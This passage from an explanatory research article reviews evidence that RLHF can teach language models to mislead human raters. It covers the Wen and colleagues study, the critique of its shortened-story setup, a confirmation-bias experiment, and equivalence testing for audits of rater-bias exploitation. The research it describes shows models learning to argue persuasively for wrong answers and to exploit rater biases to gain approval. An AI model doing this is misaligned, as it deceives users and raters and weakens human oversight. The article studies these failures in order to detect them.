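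The story results carried over to new raters in one sense, because the reward models had learned from other people's verdicts. But each task had only one panel of raters, and Wen and colleagues compared outputs only before and after training, so they could not show that the effect grew with optimization. When they rewarded correctness directly as a control, acceptance of wrong answers rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem rather than training in general.

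### The dispute over the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the training code and challenged this interpretation. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), but the code cut them to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories at all. Under these conditions, a model can rarely work out the right answer, but it can learn to argue persuasively for a wrong one.

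Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, unlike in the original setup.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique. They said that many training systems shorten long texts, and that they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. That fairly describes some rating work, but their original paper presented the setup as standard practice without mentioning either restriction.

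Even if the critique is right, people approved more wrong answers. But it offers another explanation for why correctness didn't improve, and it weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect. That explanation may be incomplete, because Wen and colleagues report that correctness did improve when they rewarded it directly. If that run used the same shortened stories, the models could have learned more than they did.

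In the repeat experiment, Chandna and colleagues tracked accuracy and reward-model scores, but no people judged the new outputs. The 28% of answers that were still wrong might have become more convincing even as the total number of errors fell. On the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the prompts, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if problems like this explained most of the effect on that task.

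### Confirmation bias without an optimizer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied an error that an optimizer could plausibly exploit, but their experiment had no optimizer. They gave 106 people 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was right most of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

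The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Some participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. The group with suggestions answered 73% of the questions correctly, and the other group 74%. Anyone who had accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%.

A person who weighed the evidence perfectly would become *less* confident in wrong answers on average, although a search that finds no contradiction can be a good reason to become more confident in an answer that later proves wrong. Confirmation bias could explain why participants became more confident on average instead. Online sources may also be misleading on the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, or participants may have given GPT-4's answer too little weight at first and then corrected for this. The experiment can't separate these explanations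 because everyone saw the answer before researching.

The study also shows why fresh raters matter. In the first wave of 67 people, those who received suggestions did significantly worse on all three main measures, but in the second wave of 39 there was no significant difference on any of them.

The extended version of *Confirmation Bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that tested having people read arguments for both answers as a possible remedy. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

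| Finding | Wen and colleagues | Recchia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Net shift beyond exact repeats | Approval of wrong outputs rose, but there were no exact repeats | Confidence in wrong answers rose, but there were no exact repeats |
| Recurs with fresh raters | Partly, since reward models trained on other people's verdicts | Confidence rose in both groups, but there was no separate replication |
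| Grows with optimization | Measured only before and after training | Not tested |
| No better results on known answers | Yes, though the shortened stories may explain it | Yes, accuracy was no better than accepting every answer |

### Claiming that there is no important shift

A developer who wants to show that a feature does not matter cannot rely on a nonsignificant result in McNemar's test. With 200 pairs and a flip rate of 30%, the test would miss a true shift of 5 percentage points about three-quarters of the time.

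Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The team first chooses a margin, the smallest shift it would consider important. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a shift above the margin and one to rule out an equally large shift in the other direction. In practice, the team can claim equivalence if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.)

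Suppose adding headings to 1,000 answers gains approval for 160 of them and loses it for 140. The net shift is 2 percentage points, and the 90% interval runs from about −0.8 to 4.8. The team can rule out a shift of 5 points but not one of 4.

Two systems can pass an equivalence test and still differ slightly. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared two systems on a 5-point scale with an equivalence margin of 0.25. The difference was 0.115, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229, so the systems counted as equivalent even though the interval excludes zero. Optimization could still exploit a difference this small, even if a listener might never notice it.

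The test has to be two-sided because an optimizer can avoid a feature that raters dislike as easily as it can add one they like. A one-sided test makes more sense for other purposes, such as deciding whether LLM judges can replace human annotators. In simulations for *AltRA-Test* (2026), a test designed for that decision, judges better than the humans passed 98.4% of the time under a rule that required them only to be good enough. They passed 3.0% of the time under an equivalence rule, because that rule counts better judges as different.

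Teams can also use equivalence testing to check that two versions of an answer have equal merit. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), people compared 250 pairs of original and altered answers on a 5-point scale. Every average rating fell within 0.06 of the point that meant equal quality, well inside the equivalence margin of 0.30. This supports using those pairs to test LLM judges for bias, unless the same features also influenced the people.

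### How wide should the margin be?

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is only about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) bases its margin on how much human annotators vary. Such margins are reasonable for judging whether a difference would stand out from ordinary variation. They are less suitable for an audit of exploitation, because noisier raters would justify a wider margin, which would make it easier to dismiss a shift that an optimizer could use.

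A safer margin would depend on how hard the developer plans to optimize. Suppose a team would accept a rise in the share of answers with headings from 10% to at most 20%. By the formula above, it could tolerate a shift of about 2 points at β = 10. With a flip rate of 30% and no true shift, it would need about 6,400 pairs for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence. Wen and colleagues paid between $1.50 and $3 per verdict on the story task. At two verdicts per pair, the 12,800 verdicts would cost about $19,000 to $38,000, not counting any exact repeats. At β = 50, the tolerable shift falls to about 0.4 points, and the team would need more than 150,000 pairs to check this one feature.
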